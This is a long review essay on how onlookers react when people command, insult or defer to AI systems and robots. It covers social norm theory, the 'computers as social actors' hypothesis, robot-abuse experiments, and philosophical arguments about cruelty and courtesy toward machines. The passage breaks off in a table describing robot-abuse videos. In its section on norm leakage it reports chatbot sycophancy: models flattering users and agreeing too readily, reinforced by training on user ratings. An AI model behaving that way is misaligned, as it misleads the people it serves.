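# How People React to Seeing Others Command, Insult or Defer to AI, and What This Does to Social Norms and AI Deployment

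## What bystanders see, and the steps from a reaction to a norm

People now give orders to AI systems, swear at them and follow their advice in front of others, in shops and offices, on pavements and at home. A bystander is someone who sees or hears such an exchange but is not the system's user. Research on bystanders is young, and much of it grew out of work on robot abuse, meaning verbal or physical behaviour towards a robot that would count as aggression if directed at a person or an animal.

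Suppose that a customer in a café swears at a service robot that has brought the wrong order, and that six people in the queue hear it. The scene raises five questions:

1. What do the people in the queue feel?
2. How do they judge the customer?
3. Does anyone step in?
4. Does their idea of how people normally treat robots, or ought to treat them, change?
5. Does the café, the company that runs the robot or a public authority respond?

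The answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict the answer to the next. Someone can feel uncomfortable and keep quiet, and most people do keep quiet even when the victim is human. *Defending Others Online* lists the usual reasons: each extra onlooker makes everyone feel less responsible, people fear looking foolish, and they take the inaction of others as a sign that nothing is wrong. Bystanders' judgement of a person does not reliably predict how they behave either. People who break norms attract anger, gossip and punishment, but research reviewed in *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* finds that they also come across as powerful and high in status. Bystanders may give way to a person who looks powerful, which encourages further violations. People in the queue could therefore think badly of the customer and still let the customer influence how they behave.

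### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Answering the fourth question requires distinguishing two kinds of social norm, or shared expectation about behaviour. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) argued that psychologists had been conflating the two. A descriptive norm is what people think most others do, and it works as evidence that the behaviour is probably sensible. An injunctive norm is what people think most others approve or disapprove of, and it works through the prospect of social reward or punishment. The two usually coincide, but they can differ. In the café, the swearing is further evidence that people talk to robots like this, which weakens a descriptive norm of civility. If the woman next in line tells the customer to stop, and others nod, everyone within earshot learns that people disapprove of swearing at the robot, which strengthens the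 injunctive norm.

A single violation may not weaken a descriptive norm. Cialdini and colleagues tested this with litter. In their first experiment, 139 hospital visitors walked back to their cars through a parking garage that the researchers had either cleaned or littered. On the way, a member of the research team posing as a passer-by either dropped a handbill in front of them or just walked past. The visitors then found the same handbill under their windscreen wiper. In the littered garage, 54% of those who had seen the person litter threw their handbill on the ground, compared with 32% of those who had not. In the clean garage, 6% of those who had seen the person litter did so, compared with 14% of those who had not. Cialdini and colleagues explained the lower figure in the clean garage by suggesting that a lone litterer draws attention to how clean everyone else has left the place.

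The drop on the clean floor was too small to be statistically reliable by itself, and so was a similar drop in their second experiment. In that experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, 18% littered on a clean path and 10% on a path with a single handbill. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists the results of a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues as mixed. People again littered less in clean places, but the effect of a single piece of litter was contrary to the original finding. By the 1990 account, one insult in a café full of polite customers might therefore make others in the queue more mindful of their manners, but by the replication it would make them less so.

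Most people in the queue have rarely watched a stranger talk to a robot, so their descriptive norm, their sense of how people usually behave, is based on little evidence. A single vivid case may well change it more than one handbill changes anyone's view of littering. This is an inference from the theory, and the litter studies did not test it.

The effect of disapproval can depend on who voices it. In *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) used a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. They told 122 students about a player who had kept 80 points out of 100, and showed them a message calling this player selfish. Half the students believed that the short-changed player had written the message, and half believed that an uninvolved third party had. Those who thought it came from the third party expected other students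 to give more (29 points on average, against 26) and to approve of giving more (32 against 28). They also gave more when their own turn came (37 points against 31). The difference in giving was 0.42 standard deviations (effect size d). A second experiment, which used fines instead of messages, produced the same pattern.

In both experiments, the students' beliefs about what others would do predicted their own giving, but their beliefs about what others would approve of did not. No group saw the unfair split without a rebuke, so the experiments cannot show that a rebuke works better than silence. By analogy, though, a rebuke from a customer in the queue might have more influence than one from the café's manager, who has an interest in protecting the robot.

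Bystanders' silence may also affect norms. The teenagers in *Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence* rated breaking a rule as more acceptable after they had watched peers break it, so seeing a violation can shift the injunctive norm as well as the descriptive one. When the two norms conflict, people tend to follow what they see others do. *It's All Up to My Fellow Citizens*, summarising the litter research, notes that general disapproval of littering loses influence where littering is common.

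Norms also affect the third question, whether bystanders step in. *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, a survey on distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, asked people whether they would rebuke someone who stood too close in a queue. Willingness rose by 5 percentage points when they imagined that most others would do so, and by 7 points when they imagined that most others would approve. These are small shifts in stated intentions, but they suggest that bystanders who don't know what the people around them think about robots have one less reason to speak up.

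### Why an insult to a machine might count at all

People in a queue would think little of a customer swearing at a jammed vending machine. Whether they would react differently if the machine were a robot depends partly on how people respond to machines that talk. One of the two ideas that dominate the literature on this is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something nonhuman. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that people do this more when they lack human company. Developers of AI systems do it as well as users.

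The second idea is the "computers as social actors" hypothesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues put forward in 1994. It holds that people apply the social rules they use with each other to machines that show social cues. Byron Reeves and Nass extended it to media in general as the "Media Equation". Unlike anthropomorphism, the hypothesis does not require people to believe that a machine has human qualities. On Nass's account, people respond socially without thinking, even though they deny, when asked, that a computer deserves such treatment. The proposed explanation is that for most of human history only living creatures, mainly other people, gave off rich social signals, so the brain never evolved a separate way of handling such signals from devices.

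In the classic test of politeness toward computers, a computer taught participants some facts about American culture, quizzed them and then praised its own teaching. The ten participants who rated its performance on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while the ten who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. People are similarly kinder about a teacher when the teacher is the one asking. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

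Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, in which case the effect would wear off for chatbots and robots too. She also allows that participants in 2022 may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, however, expects the hypothesis to hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give far stronger social cues than a desktop computer. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) says the question is now which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original experiments mostly involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, which differ greatly from a chatbot that remembers its user.

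The replication tested one social rule on one kind of machine. It refutes the claim that everybody responds socially to every computer, but it doesn't settle how people respond to the talking robot in the café. Some older evidence suggests that people treat talking machines differently from both tools and humans. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) describes a study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky. Users' insults did not resemble the curses people direct at a broken tool, but they were far more frequent and aggressive than those in conversations between humans.

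All of this concerns users, and applying it to bystanders takes a further step. Someone in a queue who sees a customer being rude to a robot may wince out of sympathy for the robot, or may wince at the customer's behavior without thinking about the robot at all. The second reaction can be explained without anthropomorphism or the social-actor hypothesis.

### Electric shocks for a robot

Experimental work on robot abuse began as an attempt to find the limits of the social-actor hypothesis. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) reasoned that if the hypothesis held completely for robots, people should be exactly as cruel to robots as they are to each other. They tested this by adapting Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants were told to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but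 pretended to be in growing pain and eventually begged them to stop.

In the version at the Technical University of Eindhoven, the learner was a robot with an expressive face, moving arms and a synthesised voice. Twenty students and employees taught it word combinations and raised the shock by 15 volts after each error. As the shocks grew stronger, the robot moved more intensely and protested in lines modelled on Milgram's script, such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

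All twenty participants in Eindhoven gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the Milgram experiment that served as the model, where the participant sat close to the learner, 40% went to the maximum and the average final shock was 315 volts. The Eindhoven participants showed compassion for the robot, but urging always got them to continue. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people, and that the Media Equation therefore has limits.

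That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison behind it is loose. The human figures came from Milgram's published data, so the two groups differed in decade and country as well as in whether the learner was a robot or a person. Everyone in the robot group also reached the top of the scale, so it is unclear how much further they would have gone. Bartneck and Hu (2008) note this second problem in *Exploring the abuse of robots* and cite a closer comparison, a 2006 experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues with a virtual character as the learner. In that experiment, 17 of the 23 participants who could see the character gave the strongest shock.

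In Bartneck and Hu's follow-up, twenty-five design students played for three minutes with a small crawling robot that moves towards light. They were then told that it had not evolved enough intelligence and that they must kill it with a hammer. The researchers had adjusted the sensors so that some robots found the light easily and others blundered about. Students hit the "stupid" robots three times as often as the "smart" ones, though the level of damage did not differ reliably. Several students said they felt bad ("The robot is innocent", one remarked), and almost all of those on the usable videos giggled or laughed. A camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the sessions, so the researchers could not measure how long people hesitated, as they had planned. Bartneck and Hu could not rule out that students hit the smart robots less because they thought those robots were more expensive,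 and they called the results more an indication than solid proof.

The shock experiment can be read in two ways. Either the Media Equation does not extend to abuse, or "social actor" means something different when the actor is a robot. The experiments provide little evidence about how the people in the café queue would react, because the participants did the harm themselves and the only onlooker was an experimenter who told them to continue.

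### How people address AI, and how little of it others see

Ordinary use is far from shocks and hammers, and the best picture of it comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic drew the conversations at random from its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Its analysis tool, Clio, used a language model to assign each conversation one of five labels for the user's tone.

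| Tone | What the label covers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual markers of politeness | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests, appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning language | 0.9% |
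| Deferential | Excessive politeness or apology that lowers the user's own authority | 0.4% |

"Blunt" here includes chatbot requests typed the way someone would type a web search, and does not imply hostility. The line between blunt and neutral is thin, since both lack courtesies. Some writers fear that curt habits will carry over into dealings with people, a hypothesis called norm leakage, but counting tones cannot show whether this happens. "Deferential" describes the user's phrasing, not whether the user obeys the AI. Shao and colleagues found that users adopted the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones.

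The 0.9% figure, about 2,250 rude conversations, needs the most caution. For each set of labels, Shao and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until it agreed with human coders on all ten conversations in a sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. If rudeness is as rare in WildChat as on Claude, a sample of ten would probably include no rude conversations. Privacy rules prevented them from checking the labels against the Claude conversations. Anthropic had also removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies before sharing the data, and some of those may have been abusive.

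The sample covers only people on Anthropic's free and paid consumer plans. It leaves out the company's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and has no data on smart speakers or robots, which are the systems other people overhear. Lima and Morisseau pointed out in 2025 that Apple, Amazon and Google do not release what customers say to their assistants, so outsiders can't tell how common insults are. Researchers have mostly written the insults themselves and recorded the assistants' replies.

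People usually type requests to a chatbot with no one watching. Bystanders see or hear spoken commands, encounters with robots in public places, and screenshots that someone thought worth sharing, and an outburst is easier to remember than a plain request. Someone judging from these interactions would probably overestimate how often people abuse AI. They could also underestimate it, if people are more polite when others are listening.

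An audience may also change what an insult means, though Lima and Morisseau argue this rather than show it by experiment. They say that swearing at an assistant in private does little to reinforce a social norm, because no one else is there to share it. With others in the room, a sexist insult to a female-voiced assistant will sound like a remark about women, and listeners may take it as normal behaviour or as a joke meant for the group. The insult would do little harm if everyone present were sure that nobody shared the attitude behind it, but people are rarely that sure of each other.

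## Arguments that mistreating a machine can harm people

The robot in the café is probably not a moral patient, meaning something whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. If it feels nothing, swearing at it does not wrong it, and people in the queue who disapprove need another reason. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several, most of which concern harm to the person swearing. Only one is directly about the people watching.

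### Kant's dog and Darling's robots

Immanuel Kant held that people have no duties to animals, because animals are not rational. But he still condemned a man who shoots his dog once it can no longer work. Kant thought the man damages his own humanity, because a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, carried this reasoning over to machines. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for them, similar to animal-abuse laws. Other ethicists have made related arguments, which Flattery (2023) summarises in *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights*. Put as premises, the reasoning is:

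1. Some robots behave so much like animals or people that we react to them in similar ways.
2. Someone who gets used to treating such robots cruelly becomes more likely to treat people badly.
3. We have a moral reason not to become like that.
4. We therefore have a moral reason not to be cruel to these robots, even if they feel nothing.

The argument depends on the empirical claim that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people. Darling supports this claim with evidence about animal abuse. According to *kate darling on robot ethics* (2013), an account of one of her talks, some US states look into possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in the same household. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, objects that this is only a correlation. Something else about a violent person may explain why they hurt both dogs and children. The evidence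 is also harder to apply to robots, because people believe that a yelping dog is in pain but don't believe this of a yelping robot.

A correlation would still be useful as evidence. In the same talk, Darling asked whether robot abuse might be a sign of deeper social or psychological problems, which it could be without causing them. The people in the queue might be right to be wary of the customer even if swearing at robots has never made anyone worse. Employers face the same question. In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, a robot ethicist recalls a man who wanted to know whether a colleague's repeated abuse of the company's chatbot was a matter for human resources, and the answer was that nobody knows.

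Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, reject the comparison with animals. They argue that animals have moral status because they can suffer, while robots cannot suffer and never will, except metaphorically. They also doubt that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, since farmers and abattoir workers do violence to animals for a living without becoming violent toward people. Even if cruelty to humanlike robots did make people callous, protecting robots would not be the only remedy, because robots, unlike animals, can be redesigned. Manufacturers could make them look less human and show no signs of pain.

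The philosopher John Danaher replied to Johnson and Verdicchio in *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has that another creature suffers, so a robot that behaved like a suffering animal would have a claim to similar treatment. He partly agrees with them about whether cruelty to robots spreads to people. The answer depends on evidence about robots, so the animal comparison adds little. He expects that evidence to be hard to get, because violence has many causes and research on media violence has found weak effects and led to bitter disputes. He also doubts that redesigning robots would work well, because people tend to humanise anything that seems to act for itself, as robots do by definition.

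The abattoir example is a better objection to Kant than to Darling. The dog in Kant's example is killed for practical reasons, as animals in an abattoir are. Darling is concerned with cruelty, and most slaughter is not done out of anger or for fun.

Darling has another argument, which does not depend on cruelty to robots leading to other cruelty. As quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), it assumes that society protects animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' capacities. People also become attached to robots, and can be hurt by seeing someone damage a robot they care about. This is a reason to protect a family's companion robot, but it gives little reason to protect the café's robot.

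### How a habit might spread

Kant did not explain in detail how being hard towards one kind of thing makes a person hard towards another. Two recent theories explain this in conflicting ways.

One is norm leakage. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, describe how curt habits would spread from AI to people roughly as follows:

1. A user finds that a terse command gets an answer as quickly as a polite request, and drops the courtesies.
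2. The chatbot complies. It does not object to the tone or expect an apology, and it often flatters the user or agrees too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy.
3. Each smooth reply rewards the curt style, which becomes a habit. Users also tend to give agreeable answers higher ratings, and developers train models on such ratings, so the models become more deferential still.
4. Talking to a chatbot resembles talking to a person, with turns and responsive answers, so the habit surfaces there too. The user becomes more demanding and less cooperative, and may find it odd or frustrating when a person resists.

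This partly reverses the "computers as social actors" hypothesis, which holds that people apply the manners they use with other people to machines. Gu and colleagues compare this carry-over with recycling, where people who recycle at work are more likely to do so at home. One explanation is that people like to be consistent. Another is that they infer their own attitudes from what they do.

The early steps are plausible. Most of the Claude conversations described above were blunt, though a single snapshot can't show that chatbots made anyone blunter. For the second step, Gu and colleagues cite research in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. But that research is mainly about chatbots approving of users' actions, such as how they treated a friend, rather than tolerating their tone. Evidence for the final step comes mostly from short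 experiments. In one, by Tey and colleagues, people judged a stranger's work more harshly after talking to what they believed was an AI. Gu and colleagues say that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. They also note that messaging apps had already made people brief, and that some users may practise patience with AI instead.

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue instead that transfer happens when users see the AI as conscious, whether or not it is. On their account, a humanlike face or voice leads people to attribute a mind to the machine. This activates the schema, or mental model, they use for other people, and whatever they practise under that schema carries over to how they treat people.

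The theories differ on whether someone who barks orders at a chatbot, but thinks of it as a search engine, will carry the habit over to people. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, little should carry over, because the user never activates the schema for a person. On Gu and colleagues' account, the habit could still spread if the exchange feels enough like messaging a coworker. Gu and colleagues also expect more transfer from more humanlike systems, so the disagreement is partly one of degree.

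Asking users whether they think a chatbot is conscious would not settle whether they treat it as having a mind. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Banks in which 469 people judged the behaviour of one of three social robots or a human. Participants' explanations often implied that a humanlike robot had a mind, but this did not correlate with their answers when they were asked directly. Someone who insists that a chatbot is only a program may therefore be treating it as a mind without noticing. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds carry-over in such a person can always say that the belief was implicit.

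### Keeping contexts apart, and letting off steam

The usual objection to both theories is that people can tell mistreating a machine from mistreating a person. Sweeney argues that a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it, and that people respond to its distress as they do to distress in a film. They may leave the cinema in tears and be laughing about it minutes later. We also let children watch boxing on television, and nobody concludes from it that punching people is acceptable elsewhere.

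Both sides look to violent video games for evidence, because researchers have studied them for decades. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Prescott, Sargent and Hull pooled the results of studies that followed young people over time. They found that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with a standardised effect of about 0.08 after controlling for other influences. That effect accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression. In Scientific American, the psychologist Douglas Gentile called media violence one risk factor among several and worth attention, while Christopher Ferguson called the effect too small to mean anything.

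In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games*, Mathur and VanderWeele compared the rival meta-analyses and found less conflict between them than the dispute had made it seem. Most of the effects were slightly above zero. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* reports that the two researchers saw considerable agreement on "consistent, but small, detrimental effects". The dispute has continued. Lacko and colleagues reported in 2024 that violent games had no significant effect on aggression, and a critique, *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, listed six concerns about their study, including that it inferred causes from correlations.

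If the small effect is real, people do not keep contexts entirely separate. But the effect is too small to predict how one rude customer will treat a waiter.

Games are also an imperfect guide to robots. Defenders of games point out that pressing buttons on a controller does not teach anyone to fire a gun, just as *Guitar Hero* does not teach anyone the guitar. Sweeney concedes that kicking a robot is much more like kicking a person, but she replies that it still feels different, since a robot has no warmth or sweat, and that hurting a living thing is emotionally much harder. The physical part of her reply does not apply to typed insults, because someone who insults a chatbot makes the same movements as someone who insults a colleague. The comparison with games is therefore least reassuring about verbal abuse.

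The little direct evidence available can be read in opposite ways. Sweeney cites a 2021 study of children by Hiniker and colleagues as a sign that ways of talking learnt with artificial agents are used only with those agents, while Guingrich and Graziano cite the same study as a sign that they carry over to conversations with people.

A bolder objection is that abusing robots might do some good. Sweeney suggests that it could be a safe way to let out aggression. Luria and colleagues have designed "cathartic objects" for this purpose, including a cushion that shakes harder as a person sticks more sharp tools into it. They have also proposed a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it. Guingrich and Graziano call the predicted effect "relief", where people who do something to an AI then do less of it to other people, and the opposite effect "practice".

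Research on venting gives more support to the idea that acting out anger is practice for aggression than to the idea that it brings relief. The studies that Guingrich and Graziano review suggest that acting out anger does not reduce later aggression and can increase it, unless the person also learns other ways of handling anger, as in therapy. Those studies did not involve robots that react, so they don't quite refute Luria's idea that the robot's reaction is what brings relief. But there is little or no evidence for that idea, and Guingrich and Graziano think it unwise to encourage anyone, especially children, to mistreat AI in the hope that doing so will make the person kinder.

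### What abuse shows about character

*Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) bases its case against robot abuse on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, which asks what sort of person would do a thing. The argument doesn't depend on any prediction about behaviour. Sparrow suspects that fantasy has some influence on conduct, since companies would hardly spend so much on advertising if it had none. But he thinks the dispute over media effects is so entrenched that critics of robot abuse need an argument that doesn't depend on it.

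Sparrow starts from the idea that a trait such as cruelty consists partly of what a person feels, imagines and enjoys. On this view, only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, even knowing that it feels nothing. Cruelty is a vice, so others have reason to criticise the behaviour even if the person never hurts anyone. Sparrow gives the example of a man who owns two robot butlers, one black and one white. He is considerate to the white robot but swears at the black one and beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist without needing to know how the man treats his neighbours.

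One objection is that if enjoying pretend cruelty is a vice, then many people who like violent games or crime stories have it. Sparrow accepts much of this and says that someone who enjoys poring over true accounts of rape and murder may be vicious. A more practical difficulty is that bystanders cannot see motives. Sweeney mentions children who make a simulated skateboarder crash into walls, which could show violent tendencies or just a love of slapstick. It is similarly hard to tell why students giggled while hammering small robots in Bartneck and Hu's experiment. The argument also fits the café customer poorly, because someone who swears over a wrong order is usually not enjoying it and may be showing nothing worse than bad temper.

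Cruelty to a robot dog struck Sparrow as a real vice, but he felt no inclination to praise a person who pats one every day and speaks to it kindly. He gives two explanations. First, people judge failed attempts at good and evil differently. They consider attempted murder nearly as bad as murder, but give little credit for a hopelessly misguided attempt to help. Second, virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works, and a wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Vice doesn't require this wisdom, so a foolish person can still be cruel.

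Sparrow makes an exception for bystanders who wince on seeing a robot dog kicked. They may be reacting out of concern for real dogs, which he counts as evidence of a kind disposition. Their discomfort can therefore reflect well on them even if stroking the robot would not.

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) rejects the asymmetry. He argues that vice also takes practical knowledge, since a person has to know a robot's weak points to harm it.

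Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran the first experiment on whether observers condemn cruelty to robots more than they praise kindness. They wrote 40 short descriptions of people's behaviour towards robots, covering four virtues at ten levels from very bad to very good. Each of 146 adults in the United States read four descriptions from a single level, and rated how virtuous the person was and how permissible the action was. If observers condemned cruelty more, a graph of virtue against permissibility would rise steeply and then flatten out. Such a curve fitted hardly better than a straight line. An S-like cubic curve fitted best, explaining about half the variation, and Wang and colleagues concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

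The result counts against Sparrow's impression, formed at conferences and seminars, that many people share his intuitions. It is not conclusive, because answers to the three questions about permissibility agreed poorly with each other (a reliability of 0.29, where 1 is perfect), which makes the graph less precise, and because participants read about events instead of watching them. A survey also cannot refute Sparrow's main claim, which is about how people ought to judge. Still, the experiment suggests that people in the café queue may well think better of a customer who is conspicuously nice to the robot, whether or not the customer deserves it.

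### When courtesy is the problem

Sparrow considers kindness to robots morally neutral at best. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, go further and argue that treating a chatbot as a person offends the user's own dignity.

They base this on a view of dignity as a standing that people grant each other. If a stranger has his foot on yours, you can tell him to move without persuading him that the world would be better for it. By making the demand you claim authority, and by addressing it to him you recognise that he can understand and answer it. This respect has to be mutual, and someone who recognises another's authority without being recognised in return has submitted. Chatbots cannot recognise anyone's authority, because they have no moral attitudes, so a user who treats one as an equal places themselves beneath it.

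They give the example of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul. A horse in the senate is perhaps funny, but forcing senators to listen to its "opinions" humiliates them. By the same reasoning, thanking a toaster is harmless, but a company policy requiring staff to ask the canteen fridge nicely to keep the food fresh would not be.

On this account, a plain command, such as a request for the weather forecast, is harmless. Asking a chatbot which news sources are reliable is riskier, because it presupposes judgement that the machine lacks. Complaining to a chatbot, taking its advice and treating it as a companion are worse. The terse commands that worry Gu and colleagues are therefore the proper way to address a machine, and the indignity lies in deferring to it.

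Danaher's claim that behaviour is the best evidence of a mind can be used against the premise about what chatbots lack. Courtesy also probably does not always grant authority. People say "please" out of habit or for the benefit of others who can hear them, as a parent may do when thanking a smart speaker in front of a child. The argument is more convincing where people have no choice, as when a company makes angry customers complain to a chatbot that apologises.

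The two positions agree more about design than about politeness. Gu and colleagues do not think that politeness to AI has value in itself, and they suggest deliberately non-human voices and interfaces so that users keep human and AI contexts distinct. Van der Rijt and colleagues also want chatbots to stop imitating people. Guingrich and Graziano accept AI becoming more humanlike if it encourages considerate behaviour.

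### Learning by watching

So far the harm has fallen on the person who deals with the machine. Norm leakage in particular cannot explain how it would reach the rest of the queue, because the people there get no compliant replies to reward them. David Levy's argument, which Sweeney quotes from a 2009 paper, can. Levy warned that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to think such behaviour acceptable towards people. It rests on these premises:

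1. People learn how to behave partly by watching others and seeing what happens to them.
2. Someone who watches a person abuse a robot usually sees nothing bad happen to that person.
3. The watcher regards the robot as enough like a person for the lesson to apply to people.

The first premise comes from Albert Bandura's work on social learning in the 1960s, and few psychologists would dispute it. In Levy's argument, children imitate the person abusing the robot. Guingrich and Graziano use the same theory to argue that children could imitate the AI, so a patient, polite assistant could teach them to be patient and polite. A child in the café could learn from both the customer's swearing and the robot's courteous reply, and the theory alone does not predict which would influence the child more.

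Whether anything bad happens to the abuser depends on the other people present. A rebuke changes the lesson, and so might laughter.

Sweeney objects to the last premise. Children who see a parent hit a frozen laptop do not conclude that hitting people is fine, so they would draw that conclusion from seeing someone hit a robot only if they class robots with people in some respect. The objection is fair for laptops but less clearly so for a machine that talks. If Guingrich and Graziano's theory is right, the watchers who generalise from robots to people would be those who see a mind in the robot.

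Bystanders can also learn only that people swear at robots, without grouping robots with people. This change in descriptive norm, discussed earlier, could make robot abuse more common without affecting manners between people. A simpler harm is that the families in the queue have to hear the customer swear, whether at a robot, a waiter or nobody. Sweeney notes that someone who swears loudly where children may be present can be charged with disturbing the peace.

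### Which premises can be tested

Experiments cannot show whether enjoying pretend cruelty is a vice, whether kindness to a robot deserves praise, or whether courtesy to a chatbot is demeaning. They can test these claims:

| Claim | Argument that depends on it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty to robots makes people harsher to people | Kant's argument, extended to robots | Assign people at random to treat a robot badly or well, then measure how they treat a stranger |
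| People who are cruel to robots tend to be cruel to people | Robot abuse as a warning sign | Compare people's treatment of robots with independent reports of how they treat others |
| Curt habits build up with use and spread to similar settings | Norm leakage | Follow new users for months alongside people who do not use AI, and compare how they write to colleagues |
| Habits spread only if the user sees a mind in the AI | Guingrich and Graziano's theory | Keep the conversation the same, vary how conscious the AI seems, and measure implicit beliefs as well as stated ones |
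| Abusing a robot releases anger | Catharsis | Provoke people, let half of them abuse a robot that reacts, and compare later aggression |
| Observers condemn cruelty to robots more than they praise kindness | Sparrow's impression that others share his intuitions | Repeat the 2026 experiment with events that people watch and a more reliable measure |
| Watchers apply what they see done to a robot to people | Learning by watching | Show people robot abuse with and without a rebuke, then measure how they treat a person |

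## Video and role-play experiments: what observers feel and how they judge the person

In most studies of people who watch robot abuse rather than commit it, researchers show participants a short video or a written story, then ask how they feel and what they think of the person in it. Participants are in roughly the same position as the people in the café queue, except that they cannot step in and they know the researchers want their opinion.

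### A dinosaur, a woman and a green box

*An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2013) measured how people reacted to two clips of Pleo, a small toy robot dinosaur. In one clip, a hand stroked the robot, which purred. In the other, according to The Verge, the same hand beat it, wrapped its head in plastic and choked it with a noose. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* says the robot responded with upset crying and choking noises.

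The 40 viewers reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after the violent clip, and expressed concern for the robot. Sensors also registered more physical arousal while they watched it. Some viewers had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, and they reacted no differently from those who had never seen one. Ten minutes is very short, so this is only weak evidence against Darling's point that people become attached to their own robots. Skin conductance rises with excitement of any kind, and a noisy, thrashing robot could raise it without arousing pity, so the evidence for sympathy comes mainly from what viewers reported.

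Rosenthal-von der Pütten and two colleagues then scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched videos of the robot and, for comparison, a woman and a green box. *Humans feel empathy for robots*, a press release about the work, says affection towards the woman and the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. When the videos were violent, the scans suggested more concern for the woman than for the robot.

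The box videos should have shown how much of the reaction was to violence itself, but The Verge reported that brain activity did not differ significantly between them and the other videos. Taken literally, this would mean that people responded to an attack on a box as they did to an attack on a woman. Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the videos, because one participant had felt sorry for the attacker, who seemed to hurt her hand on the box. With only 14 participants, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the responses were the same. This applies to the similar responses to affection as well.

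For *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded brain waves from 15 adults looking at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. They focused on the P3, a wave that typically appears about a third of a second after someone sees something significant. The later part of the P3 was larger for painful pictures, whether the hand was human or robotic. The earlier part was larger only for painful pictures of human hands, though this difference between human and robot hands narrowly missed statistical significance.

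Chin, Haring and Kim (2023), in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, interpret both sets of findings as signs that people use some of the same brain circuits to empathise with robots and with humans. Brain activity alone cannot establish this, because regions such as the amygdala and insula respond to many things besides another's pain. It is safer to conclude that people feel bad when they watch someone hurt a lifelike robot, though probably less bad than if the victim were a person. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, add that earlier studies used a limited range of images and explicit depictions of pain. Watching a customer snap at a waiter robot is much milder than watching such depictions.

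### Three robots and three kinds of violence

People may feel more for a robot that looks more human. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, tested this by randomly assigning 201 people to watch one of three online videos, each about 35 seconds long, while a webcam recorded their faces. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly reports the same experiment with some further measures. The two papers have the same videos, number of participants, mean age (43.60), count of men and women, and average anger score, so they provide a single set of evidence.

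| | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the video showed | A person breaks off its legs one by one | People laugh at it, kick it and push it over | People laugh at it, taunt it, hit it and shove it |
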